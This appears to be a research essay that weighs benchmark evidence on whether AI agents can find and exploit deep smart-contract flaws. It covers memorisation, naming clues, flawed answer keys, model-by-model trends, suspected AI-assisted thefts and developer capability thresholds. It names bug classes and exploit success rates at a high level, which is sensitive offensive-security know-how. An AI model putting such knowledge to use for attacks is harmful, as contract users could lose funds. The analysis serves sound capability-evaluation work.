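When an agent names the flaw in a famous hacked contract, it may have worked out what the code does, remembered the incident, or noticed a revealing name in the code. Sometimes the answer key is wrong, and the agent gets credit for naming a flaw that doesn't exist. A benchmark counts all of these as success, but only understanding the code will help an agent find a deep flaw that nobody has described before.

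### Old thefts and recent ones

An agent may find a known bug because it remembers which function was exploited in that contract, and this memory won't help it with new contracts the way understanding reentrancy would. To look for this kind of memory, Huang and colleagues compared scores on 455 CyberChainBench cases from before 2025 with scores on 86 cases from 2025 or later.

| Model and task | Before 2025 | 2025 or later | Drop in points |
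|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, detection | 36.3% | 20.9% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detection | 39.1% | 26.7% | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exploitation | 44.9% | 38.8% | 6.1 |

The detection drops are probably not due to chance. For Opus 4.7, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 6 to 25 points. Huang and colleagues suspect the models are recalling older incidents, because those have more public write-ups, and a write-up usually names both the type of flaw and the affected function. They say the 86 later cases date from after the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested.

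The developers' dates contradict this. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives December 1, 2025. Huang and colleagues took their cases from a copy of DeFiHackLabs dated March 7, 2026, so only incidents from roughly the five weeks before that date could be newer than Opus 4.7's training data. Opus 4.7 could have learned about most of the 86 cases.

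Cutoff dates are also less precise than they look. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes the date up to which a model's knowledge is most reliable from the date its training data ends, and for one model these are five months apart. The smart contract auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) puts Opus 4.6's cutoff at May 2025, three months earlier than Anthropic's help page does. A researcher who relies on the earlier date may treat a case as new when it was already in the model's training data.

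Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff as January 2025, so almost all of the 86 cases were new to the model. If memory explained the drop in detection, Gemini's score should have fallen much further than Opus 4.7's, but it fell by 3 points less.

This is evidence that the recent cases are harder to detect for some reason other than memory. It isn't conclusive, because the 3-point difference has a margin of error of up to 14 points. Write-ups also accumulate for years after a theft, so Opus 4.7 may have seen only brief accounts of many recent incidents.

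The benchmark's difficulty tiers do not seem to explain the drop. Even if all of the roughly 60 hard cases were recent and the other 26 recent cases were medium, Opus 4.7 would have detected about 29% of the recent cases at its average rate for each tier, but it detected only 21%. However, a flaw can be hard to find for reasons the tiers do not capture. For example, recent cases may more often lack published source code, or developers may have learned to avoid the most familiar mistakes. Huang and colleagues do not report how the recent cases differ from the older ones in these ways.

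The smaller drop in exploitation is even harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that memory helps less when an agent has to write working code. A simpler explanation is that the hints in the exploitation test already give agents the facts they might remember. The drop could also be due to chance, since it is only 6 points and the margin of error is about 14. That margin is based on about 85 of the 200 exploitation cases being recent, as the published averages imply.

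EVMbench has a similar problem, since most of its audit reports were public before developers trained the models. The benchmark blocks web access during the test and includes a marker text that lets developers filter it out of future training data. OpenZeppelin points out that neither step removes what a model has already learned from the reports.

If memory were the main source of EVMbench's detection scores, agents should do worse on incidents that occurred after their release. In Peng and colleagues' tests, seven of eight configurations did better on the 22 new incidents than on the older contest code. This shows that newer cases are not always harder for agents, but it does not rule out memory, because the two tests differ in other ways, including the number of flaws per project.

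Peng and colleagues conclude that scores on contest code do not reliably predict scores on real incidents. The evidence depends heavily on one configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which came second of 26 on the contest code and last of eight on the new incidents. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.36 for all eight configurations and 0.79 without Gemini. Memorisation does not obviously explain Gemini's fall, because its cutoff is earlier than those of the Claude models that outperformed it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation. Bad luck may have played a part, since Gemini was graded on only 20 incidents, of which it found 6.

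### Clues in the names

A model can also identify a bug from the wording of the code without following what the code does. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) tested this with 88 pairs of short contracts. In each pair, one contract had a flaw and the other was almost identical but lacked it. A model that understood the flaw would report it only in the first contract.

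In the original collection, the name of the file or the vulnerable function stated which flaw the example illustrated. Susan and colleagues tested the models on the original code, then renamed the contracts, functions, parameters and variables and tested them again. They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of flaws found + 1 − share of false alarms) / 2

Here the share of false alarms is the proportion of contracts without the flaw in which the model reported it anyway. A model that reports every contract scores 0.5, as does one that reports none or guesses at random. The published counts give these averages:

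| Measure | Original names | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 52% | 31% |
| False alarms | 29% | 23% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.62 | 0.54 |

With the clues gone, the models were only slightly better than chance at telling the two contracts apart. Every model found fewer flaws. The balanced accuracy of Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode, the highest of any model on the original code, fell from 0.72 to 0.57. The models' scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 on the original code but only from 0.49 to 0.57 after the renaming, so much of the better models' advantage had come from using the names.

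Telling the models to reason step by step did not restore the lost accuracy. They found even fewer flaws (23%) and raised fewer false alarms (16%), which suggests that they became more cautious but no better at telling flawed contracts from sound ones.

Susan and colleagues also gave the models a report from Slither, an established scanner. This raised balanced accuracy by about 0.03, but the models often repeated Slither's findings without much scrutiny. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the number of findings that matched Slither's rose by 354%. An agent with a scanner could get a similar boost on bugs that fit the scanner's rules, but that would be little evidence that it can find other flaws.

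These figures are not a direct guide to how current agents perform. Susan and colleagues tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS series, and their price limit excluded leading models such as Claude Opus 4.5. They also gave each model a single prompt and no way to run the code, while an agent can test a suspected bug and discard it if the attack fails.

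The collection is also an imperfect model of real contracts. Developers do not name functions after the bugs inside them, so the clue was unusually strong. A sensible auditor might also leave some of the listed defects, such as unused code or an outdated compiler, out of a security report, which would lower the scores under both conditions.

Names can also be legitimate evidence, because they are one of the main ways programmers show what code is for. The faulty line at Redacted Cartel looked wrong only to a reviewer who knew what an allowance was for. A fairer test would keep names that describe what a function should do and remove those that hint at a flaw. Researchers could run it on recent incidents with current agents, and include deep flaws, which this collection of short examples hardly covers.

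### Flaws that were not there

OpenZeppelin reviewed part of EVMbench in March 2026, about two weeks after its release. To reduce the influence of memory, its researchers looked at audits dated after August 2025. They found at least four entries, all labelled high severity, that they say nobody could exploit:

| Alleged flaw | Why OpenZeppelin says it does not work |
|---|---|
| Reentrancy in a trading pool | Each repeated call still reduces the caller's balance, so the caller cannot withdraw more than they own. |
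| Reuse of a signed payment on another blockchain | The signature covers the identity of the blockchain, so it is invalid elsewhere. |
| Arithmetic that wraps around below zero | This version of the programming language cancels the transaction instead. |
| Two refunds for one order | The first cancellation erases the order's owner, so a second one fails. |

Each alleged flaw resembles a well-known bug. An agent that reports anything that looks like reentrancy would get credit for the first entry, while a more careful agent that traced the balances and found no problem would lose a point. Such errors favour pattern matching over the checking that deep flaws require.

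Four wrong entries would not change the overall results much. Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of 120 flaws (47.5%) in Peng and colleagues' tests. Without the four disputed entries, its score would be between 45.7% and 49.1%, depending on how many of the four it had reported. But ten of the 26 configurations had totals within four flaws of one another, so removing the entries could reorder the middle of the ranking. OpenZeppelin does not say how many entries it checked, so we can't calculate an error rate for the whole benchmark from its review. All four entries concern Tempo, a payments blockchain, while most of EVMbench comes from public audit contests.

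OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it benefits from doubts about a rival's benchmark. Its arguments are still fairly easy to check, because they depend on facts such as the version of the programming language.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, but it has revised the benchmark. The Decoder reported 120 flaws at launch, and OpenAI's page now lists 117, with no explanation for the change. OpenAI may have accepted some of the criticism, but it removed only three entries, and OpenZeppelin had disputed four.

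The exploitation scores provide another clue. GPT-5.3-Codex's result went from 72.2% to 71.0%, which is what would happen if OpenAI had removed one of the 24 exploitation flaws and the agent had successfully exploited it:

17.33 / 24 ≈ 72.2%, and 16.33 / 23 ≈ 71.0%

If so, at least one of the deleted flaws was exploitable in the test environment, and OpenAI must have removed it for some other reason.

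### Scores that are too low

Other features of a test can hide ability. CyberChainBench's 30-minute limit affects long attacks most, and because profit usually comes all at once, an agent that runs out of time just before it understands the attack scores zero. Huang and colleagues observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make progress later than the strongest models and more often stalled at a partial profit. It also read about five times as much text per exploitation case as GPT-5.5, so the time limit may have lowered its score more than GPT-5.5's.

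In the detection tests, Claude Opus 4.5 ran out of time on five of 40 projects in the OpenCode scaffold, and its score of 35.8% counts every flaw in those projects as missed. If it had found flaws there at the same rate as in the other 35, it would have scored about 41%. More time does not always help, though, since Peng and colleagues' agents made no profit even with six hours per incident.

The choice of scaffold and tools can also lower a score. When run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found 30.8% of the flaws, five points fewer than in OpenCode despite the unfinished projects. Custom tools raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection score from 35.0% to 37.5%, but its exploitation score was 20.8% with them and 32.0% without. These were single runs, so some of the differences may be noise. A developer who tested only one setup could still underestimate what the model can do.

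Strict grading has a similar effect in CyberChainBench's detection task. Opus 4.7 named the right function in 47.5% of cases and the right type of flaw in 55.8%, but it got both right in only 33.8%. In about 14% of cases, it found the right function but got no credit because it named the wrong type of flaw. Agents often confuse accounting errors with price manipulation, so they probably lose the most credit on flaws that involve economic reasoning.

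Giving up early, as GPT-5.4 did in the a16z crypto study, also lowers deep scores more than shallow ones.

### Effects on the gap between shallow and deep scores

Clues in the wording probably inflate shallow scores more than deep ones, because a familiar bug has familiar words and code around it. The four disputed EVMbench entries have the same effect on detection scores, since they all imitate textbook bugs. Time limits and early stopping mostly lower deep scores. All of these make the gap in scores larger than the real gap in ability.

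Memory can have the opposite effect. If an agent remembers the answers to a share m of the cases and can solve a share p of the others by reasoning, then

score = m + (1 − m) × p

Suppose an agent can solve 60% of shallow cases and 10% of deep ones by reasoning, and has memorized the answers to 20% of each. It will score 68% on the shallow cases and 28% on the deep ones. Memorization adds 8 points to the shallow score and 18 to the deep score, because the agent would have solved most of the memorized shallow cases anyway. The measured gap is therefore 40 points instead of 50, and the agent's success rate on new deep flaws will be about a third of its deep score.

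The calculation assumes that an agent that remembers an incident can solve it. That is reasonable for detection, where the agent only has to name the flaw. In exploitation, remembering a description may be nearly enough to exploit a missing permission check, but an agent attempting a price manipulation might still have most of the work to do. Memory could therefore inflate the shallow score more than the deep one. But the agent may remember more deep cases than shallow ones, because large and unusual thefts get more detailed write-ups.

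Memorization can also make scores on shallow bugs look like better predictors than they are. A model trained on more incident reports would score higher on both easy and hard cases, even if skill on one did not carry over to the other. This could explain some of the 0.77 correlation between easy and hard exploitation scores on CyberChainBench. Researchers could check by recalculating the correlation on only the cases that occurred after every model's training cutoff, but few hard cases would remain. If 11% of the 86 recent cases are hard, there are only about nine, and applying the correct cutoff dates could reduce that number further.

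## How results changed from one model generation to the next

If agents succeed on deep flaws some months after they succeed on shallow ones, a developer can treat a high score on shallow bugs as an early warning. SCONE-bench is well suited to checking for such a delay, because Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on it in 2025 and Anthropic's researchers updated it in May 2026.

### From 2% to 56% in a year

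Each of the ten models had eight attempts of up to an hour at each of the 405 contracts. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts (51%), taking a simulated $550.1 million. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 (55.9%) of the about 34 contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs. According to the researchers, the figure was 2% a year earlier.

The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 55.9% pools three models, so some cases received up to 24 attempts. One success in 34 cases would be 2.9%, not 2%, which suggests that the 2% comes from a different set of cases. But pooling can't explain most of the rise, since Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 cases from after June 1, 2025.

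Xiao and colleagues did not sort the cases by depth, so we can't tell whether the improvement began with shallow flaws and spread to deep ones. They attribute the improvement to better tool use, error recovery and persistence on long tasks. I expect those abilities to help at least as much with deep flaws as with shallow ones, but we can't check this from the published scores.

The dollar figures are even less informative about the depth of the bugs. Simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months, but two cases accounted for 92% of the money. In one of them, FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Each result counts as one solved case in a success rate, but the dollar total mostly reflects how thoroughly a model exploited a flaw it had already found.

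Xiao and colleagues examined complexity in 48 contracts that attackers robbed after January 1, 2025. They compared the money each attack yielded with the length of the code, the number of functions, the number of possible paths through the program, and similar measures. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to −0.10. With only 48 contracts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.10 runs from about −0.37 to 0.19, so a modest relationship is still possible.

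This doesn't show that deep flaws are as easy for agents as shallow ones, because code complexity was compared with the money taken, not with whether an agent succeeded. Measures of code complexity also miss much of what makes a flaw deep. Redacted Cartel's bug was one wrong name in one line, and the risk behind Moonwell's MAMO loss was not visible in the code.

The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched token contracts with no known flaws. On October 3, 2025, each agent made one attempt at each contract in simulation. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw.

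Both flaws were shallow. In one contract, a function meant to estimate rewards lacked the keyword that would have made it read-only, so it also changed balances. In the other, a function did not properly check who was entitled to collect certain fees. A real attacker exploited the second flaw four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000.

Nobody knows how many deep flaws the 2,849 contracts contained, so the sweep doesn't show that these agents could find only shallow flaws in unfamiliar code. The contracts were tokens, which usually have less financial logic than a lending platform, so they may have had few deep flaws. The sweep is better evidence that success on shallow bugs doesn't depend entirely on memory.

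### Truebit, Makina and a perfect score

For the May 2026 update, Cheng and colleagues used 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, given eight attempts at each contract, exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The published comparison includes only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how other companies' models, such as GPT-5.5, would have done.

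A perfect score on 12 cases is impressive but leaves some uncertainty. If the cases are typical, the true success rate is at least 78% with 95% confidence, because 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78. The success rate of a single attempt could be much lower. An agent with a chance p on each independent attempt solves all 12 cases with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^8)^12

which is about 49% when p is 30%. An agent that failed 70% of its individual attempts could therefore still get a perfect score about half the time.

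Cheng and colleagues name two cases that most of the models failed, Truebit and Makina. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit, and no other model exploited Makina. The Truebit attack used an integer overflow, one of the most familiar bugs in programming. Accounts of the Makina incident agree that it was a price manipulation, and BlockEden.xyz (2026), a vendor's blog, describes it as a multi-step attack that required reasoning across several protocols.

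Makina and Truebit were both hard for the models. If the type of flaw determined difficulty, we would expect most models to fail on Makina and very few to fail on Truebit. Truebit was most likely hard because its source code is unpublished. SCONE-bench normally supplies the source, but an agent working on Truebit probably had to start from compiled code.

Truebit is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that textbook bugs are always easy. Bug type may still matter, because Makina fits the expected pattern. Cheng and colleagues do not break down the other ten cases by type. If the older models solved most of the access control cases and failed most of the price manipulation cases, type would still be a useful guide to difficulty.

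Memory may also have affected the Truebit result. Cheng and colleagues put the latest knowledge cutoff at January 1, 2026, but Anthropic's help page lists only "January 2026" for Opus 4.7. Truebit lost its money on January 8 and Makina on January 20, so Opus 4.7's training data could have included early reports of the Truebit theft. I doubt a few days of news coverage would have helped much with writing a working attack.

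The $15 million gap is also hard to interpret. If the runner-up was Opus 4.7, which also solved Truebit, much of the gap probably came from Mythos Preview taking more money from contracts that both models exploited. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to solve every case, but the real Makina attacker took only $4 million to $5 million.

The researchers calculate that takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, faster than before. Truebit alone lost $26.2 million in the real attack, so this rate depends heavily on which models could exploit the overflow in Truebit's unpublished code. It is very weak evidence about progress on deep flaws in general.

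### Four results that do not form a trend

Between March and June 2026, four studies produced very different figures for exploitation:

| Study | Result | Model | Hints about the flaw | Attempts per case | Time limit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, March | 0 of 110 | Five agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | None | One by each agent | 6 hours | 22 incidents after mid-February 2026, each with one serious logic flaw |
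| Park and Gleason, April | 2 of 20 | GPT-5.4 | Type of flaw | Not given | Not given | Price manipulation on Ethereum |
| Cheng and colleagues, May | 12 of 12 | Claude Mythos Preview | None | Eight | One hour in the original benchmark | Thefts reported after January 1, 2026 |
| Huang and colleagues, June | 33.2% | GPT-5.5 | Type of flaw and function | One session, with unlimited drafts | 30 minutes | About 22 hard cases from 2020 to 2026 |

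In date order, the results are 0%, 10%, 100% and 33.2%. The rise to 100% within two months and the later fall do not show a trend in agents' ability. The first three results count successes, while the 33.2% is an average share of the original attackers' profits.

In December 2025, Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent cases on SCONE-bench. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was one of the agents that exploited none of the 22 incidents in March. The newer model is very unlikely to have been that much worse, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

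Hints and time limits don't explain the spread in results. The agents in April and June knew the type of flaw, which should have raised their scores, but Mythos Preview did much better without that help. The agents in March had the longest known time limit and the worst result. However, the 30-minute limit might explain some of the failures in June, when the agents attempted the longest attacks.

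The choice of model matters. Cheng and colleagues also report results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary software such as the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. A model that succeeds about ten times as often there should also do better on smart contracts, but we can't tell from these results how much better.

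Repeated attempts could explain another large part of the spread. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 10% chance of solving each of Park and Gleason's 20 cases on every attempt, it would solve about 11 with eight attempts per case, compared with two with one attempt. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the agent often made the same mistake in every run. Xiao and colleagues found that extra attempts help newer models less than they helped models from a year earlier.

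SCONE-bench agents start with ample funds, while Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens needed for each attack. This could turn a simple exploit into one with several steps.

The tests also used different kinds of cases. Park and Gleason used only price manipulation, the June figure covers only the hardest tier of CyberChainBench, and the 12 cases in May were a mixture of recent attacks. When Xiao and colleagues built the original benchmark, they removed attacks they judged to be outside an agent's abilities, such as those that relied on stolen keys. This is sensible for a test of contract code, but it makes the remaining set of cases more favourable to agents.

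Researchers could separate these explanations by running one model under two sets of conditions. Mythos Preview could attempt the 22 incidents from March with a single try and no starting money, or Opus 4.6 could attempt them with eight tries and ample funds. Park and Gleason wrote that they planned to test Mythos Preview on their 20 cases once they had access, but they do not appear to have published a result. That result would be especially useful because all 20 cases require economic reasoning.

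### Newer models on the same cases

A fairer comparison keeps the cases and the scaffold fixed and changes only the model. CyberChainBench allows this for three GPT models in Codex and two Claude models in Claude Code. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Detection, easy | Detection, hard | Exploitation, easy | Exploitation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 30.7 |
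| GPT-5.5 | 43.2 | 27.9 | 39.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2 | 23.0 | 39.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 26.2 | 41.8 | 25.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 0 on the hard exploitation cases. GPT-5.4 scored 30.7 in tests that Park and Gleason published in April 2026. With about 22 cases, that is roughly the difference between solving none and solving seven. If the two models were equally able, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time.

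These scores fit the idea that success on hard flaws follows success on easy ones after a delay. Within five months, GPT-5.4 did better on hard exploitation cases than GPT-5.2 had done on easy ones. In detection, this did not happen until GPT-5.5, which found 27.9% of the hard flaws, slightly more than the 25.8% of easy flaws that GPT-5.2 had found.

We still can't say how long the delay is. Huang and colleagues did not test any model older than GPT-5.2, and one might already have scored 25 on easy cases. If a model from August 2025 had done so, for example, the delay for exploitation could be up to eight months instead of five. We also can't tell whether the delay would be the same at higher scores, because no model has come close to 60% on either tier.

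The more recent gains were mainly on hard cases. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the easy exploitation score stayed at about 40, while the number of hard flaws detected rose from 11 to 17 of 61. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the easy detection score did not change and the hard exploitation score doubled. Any one of these changes could be luck, but the hard score improved more than the easy score on both tasks for both pairs of models.

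The gap between easy and hard cases also narrowed faster in exploitation than in detection. Across the three GPT models, it fell from 24.7 points to 6.6 in exploitation, but only from 19.2 to 15.3 in detection. The exploitation agents were told where the flaw was, so the GPT models may have improved faster at carrying out complicated attacks than at finding complicated flaws, although the small number of hard exploitation cases makes this uncertain.

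The comparison holds the cases fixed but not the models' familiarity with them, so memory could account for some of these gains.

A constant delay also requires fairly steady progress, and recent progress in computer security has been uneven. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. A developer relying on the earlier trend would therefore have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability much later.

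Results on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws with graded milestones, show a similar jump. Cheng and colleagues report that no model before Opus 4.6 made any progress on gaining control inside the browser engine's sandbox. Less than four months after the release of Opus 4.6, they reported that Mythos Preview could get past the sandbox on more than half of the flaws. Mythos Preview was not simply the next model in the same series, so this interval may reflect Anthropic's release schedule more than how long one ability takes to follow another.

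### Models released since June 2026

The low scores from March and April came from models that are now well behind the best. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, their overall cyber abilities were the strongest of any model the company had released. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. The four tests Anthropic names in its summary, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, involve browsers and other ordinary software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made large gains on browser flaws and long attack scenarios.

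Given these results, current agents would probably beat the smart-contract scores from the spring, but we can't infer by how much, or whether the gains would be larger on deep flaws than on shallow ones. Taking control of a browser's memory and manipulating prices for profit both require long sequences of correct steps, but only price manipulation requires an agent to judge whether a series of trades will make money.

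*Beyond Copying* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the March study, introduces a newer smart-contract benchmark that is better suited to studying depth. The researchers rebuilt 203 known cases, none of them shared with EVMbench, SCONE-bench or CyberChainBench. For each case, they made versions that kept the flaw but changed the conditions for reaching it. For example, a user might have to register before calling the vulnerable function. The researchers checked that the original attack failed, that an adapted one worked, and that legitimate users could still use the contract.

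This design can add steps to an attack while keeping the same bug. The CyberChainBench tiers can't isolate the effect of added steps, because their easy and hard cases differ in many ways at once. The extra conditions don't necessarily require more economic reasoning, though, so they test only one part of depth.

The added conditions had no consistent effect on detection. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max identified 39.3% of the flaws in the original versions and 42.6% in versions with two changed conditions. GLM-5.2 identified 37.7% in both. We would expect this because a correct description of a flaw remains correct when an attack needs another step.

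The scores are also noisy. Qwen3.8-Max fell to 19.7% on one set of single changes, and GLM-5.2 lost 6.6 points on a control version in which the original attack still worked. Each version included only 61 cases.

When the researchers gave agents the published answers, the changed conditions lowered success by an average of 10.9 percentage points across detection, exploitation and patching. Agents could therefore adapt many known answers, but not all. The six models came from Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google's open-weight Gemma series, so the study provides no direct evidence about the strongest agents. Testing successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models on these matched versions would show more directly whether success on longer attacks follows success on shorter ones.

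### Suspected AI-assisted thefts in 2026

Real thefts could show which flaws attackers exploit with AI, without the selection involved in building a benchmark. But it is usually unclear whether an attacker used AI, because a blockchain records the transaction and not how someone devised it. DL News reports that security researchers have difficulty identifying specific AI-assisted hacks.

BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that attackers took at least $36.7 million in six months from projects whose contracts had no published source code. Chainalysis, a blockchain research firm, links the surge in these thefts to AI-assisted exploit development. The Truebit incident alone accounts for about 71% of the total.

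The suspected cases mainly involve familiar types of bug. The Truebit bug was an overflow, and Crowdfund Insider's account of the same analysis lists arithmetic errors, access control and input validation among the things language models can look for in decompiled code. But a skilled person with a decompiler could have found the same bugs, so their type is weak evidence that anyone used AI.

Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) describes attacks in December 2025 on old contracts from Ribbon Finance, Rari Capital and Yearn. The flaw at Ribbon was a missing permission check. The article says the attacks led to speculation that attackers were using AI to reexamine forgotten code, but it presents no direct evidence of this.

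Using suspected cases to judge what AI-assisted attackers can do also risks circular reasoning. If analysts suspect AI mainly when someone exploits a simple bug in obscure code, most suspected cases will involve simple bugs. An attacker who used an agent to plan a complex price manipulation might look like an unusually skilled person working without AI and never be counted. The field record therefore can't show that AI-assisted attackers are limited to shallow flaws.

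Incidents labeled "AI" can also be quite different from one another. BlockEden.xyz's list of incidents includes a trading agent that gave away its own tokens because it misread a quantity. That was an AI failure, but it isn't evidence about whether attackers can use agents to find flaws in contracts.

Broader figures show that attacks increased, but they don't establish why. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. Smart contract exploits accounted for 125 of the 207. The median loss across all the hacks was about $219,000. Cheap AI agents could have contributed to the increase by making small thefts worthwhile, but TRM Labs does not mention AI and attributes the increase to growth in the number of projects, tokens and contracts.

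TRM Labs also says that attacks increasingly combine several contract manipulations instead of relying on one coding flaw. This would suggest a shift towards deeper flaws, nearly the opposite of what Truebit and Ribbon suggest. The firm gives no counts, so we can't tell how large the shift is or whether it began before agents became useful.

The strongest claims that attackers used AI concern two thefts in April 2026, which took about $577 million in total from Drift and KelpDAO. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) cites TRM Labs as saying that the attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. In its half-year figures, TRM Labs classifies both thefts as compromises of infrastructure, meaning the systems and credentials that control assets. Even if the attackers used AI, these cases would therefore be poor evidence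 of whether agents can find deep flaws in contract logic.

Some of the year's more exotic-looking attacks exploited simple mistakes. Zero-knowledge circuits use advanced mathematics to let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. zkSecurity, a security firm, describes the first two known exploits of live circuits, and in both cases the developers had not finished the initial setup correctly. Ethical hackers used one exploit to rescue about $1.5 million, and an attacker used the other to take 5 ETH. Auditors often leave the setup out of their reviews, as with the scripts at Makina.

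Evidence of AI use is much clearer when the people who used it report their own work. zkSecurity, which has a commercial interest in promoting its methods, says its AI-assisted process found real vulnerabilities in several cryptographic projects, including Cloudflare's CIRCL library, that would have taken a long time to audit by hand.

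## What follows for capability thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that defines which levels of ability require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity clearly describes deep ability, while Google DeepMind's level could cover many simple attacks.

### What the frameworks say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

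OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit zero-days of all severities (flaws the software's developers don't know about) in many hardened critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal.

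Hardened systems have extra defences, and their owners have usually fixed the obvious mistakes, so an attacker has to find something that scanners and auditors missed. "End-to-end" excludes tests that give the agent hints about the flaw, as CyberChainBench's exploitation task does. Novelty alone is weaker evidence of depth, since both of the new flaws that agents found in Xiao and colleagues' sweep of token contracts were shallow.

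On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model then in development. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the definition of Critical, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring its agentic use, including during training.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a single critical level for cyber. A model reaches that level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition does not mention new flaws or hardened targets. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches the critical level.

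Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, lists four thresholds, none of them for cyber offence. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one automated research. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers. The company does regard the risk as serious, since its June proposal for regulating AI developers included offensive cyber operations among four catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

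A threshold can also be a number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, presents its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template rather than a recommendation. A model meets one of the framework's thresholds if it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. CyberChainBench's hard tier starts at an estimated two hours, so an agent could solve half of those cases and still fall short of METR's example threshold.

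### The tests in recent system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers five cyber tests, none of which involves smart contracts. Two are ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The others are:

- **Firefox 147.** The agent receives crashes in an old version of the browser and tries to turn them into working attacks.
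- **OSS-Fuzz.** The agent looks for unknown flaws in fully updated open-source software, then tries to exploit them. It gets a starting point but no clues about any flaw.
- **CyScenarioBench.** The agent plans and carries out attacks with many stages on simulated networks. Irregular, which built the scenarios from scratch, keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data.

Developers have to replace these tests quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, included CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. By July 24, Anthropic had dropped it because the best models were scoring at or near the maximum. In September, Anthropic again reported results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

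The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. The model completed an attack on an enterprise network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it got as far as step 22 of 23 but never finished. It also failed to complete an attack on an industrial control system. The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured networks once it had gained access. None of the three networks had active defenders, so these results are weak evidence about hardened targets.

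### Ruling out deep ability

If a model does badly on shallow bugs, a developer may want to skip the more expensive tests on deep ones. The reasoning would be:

1. The agent fails the shallow cases.
2. It fails because it lacks the ability, and not because of some other obstacle.
3. Exploiting a deep flaw requires every ability that the shallow cases require.
4. The agent therefore cannot exploit deep flaws.

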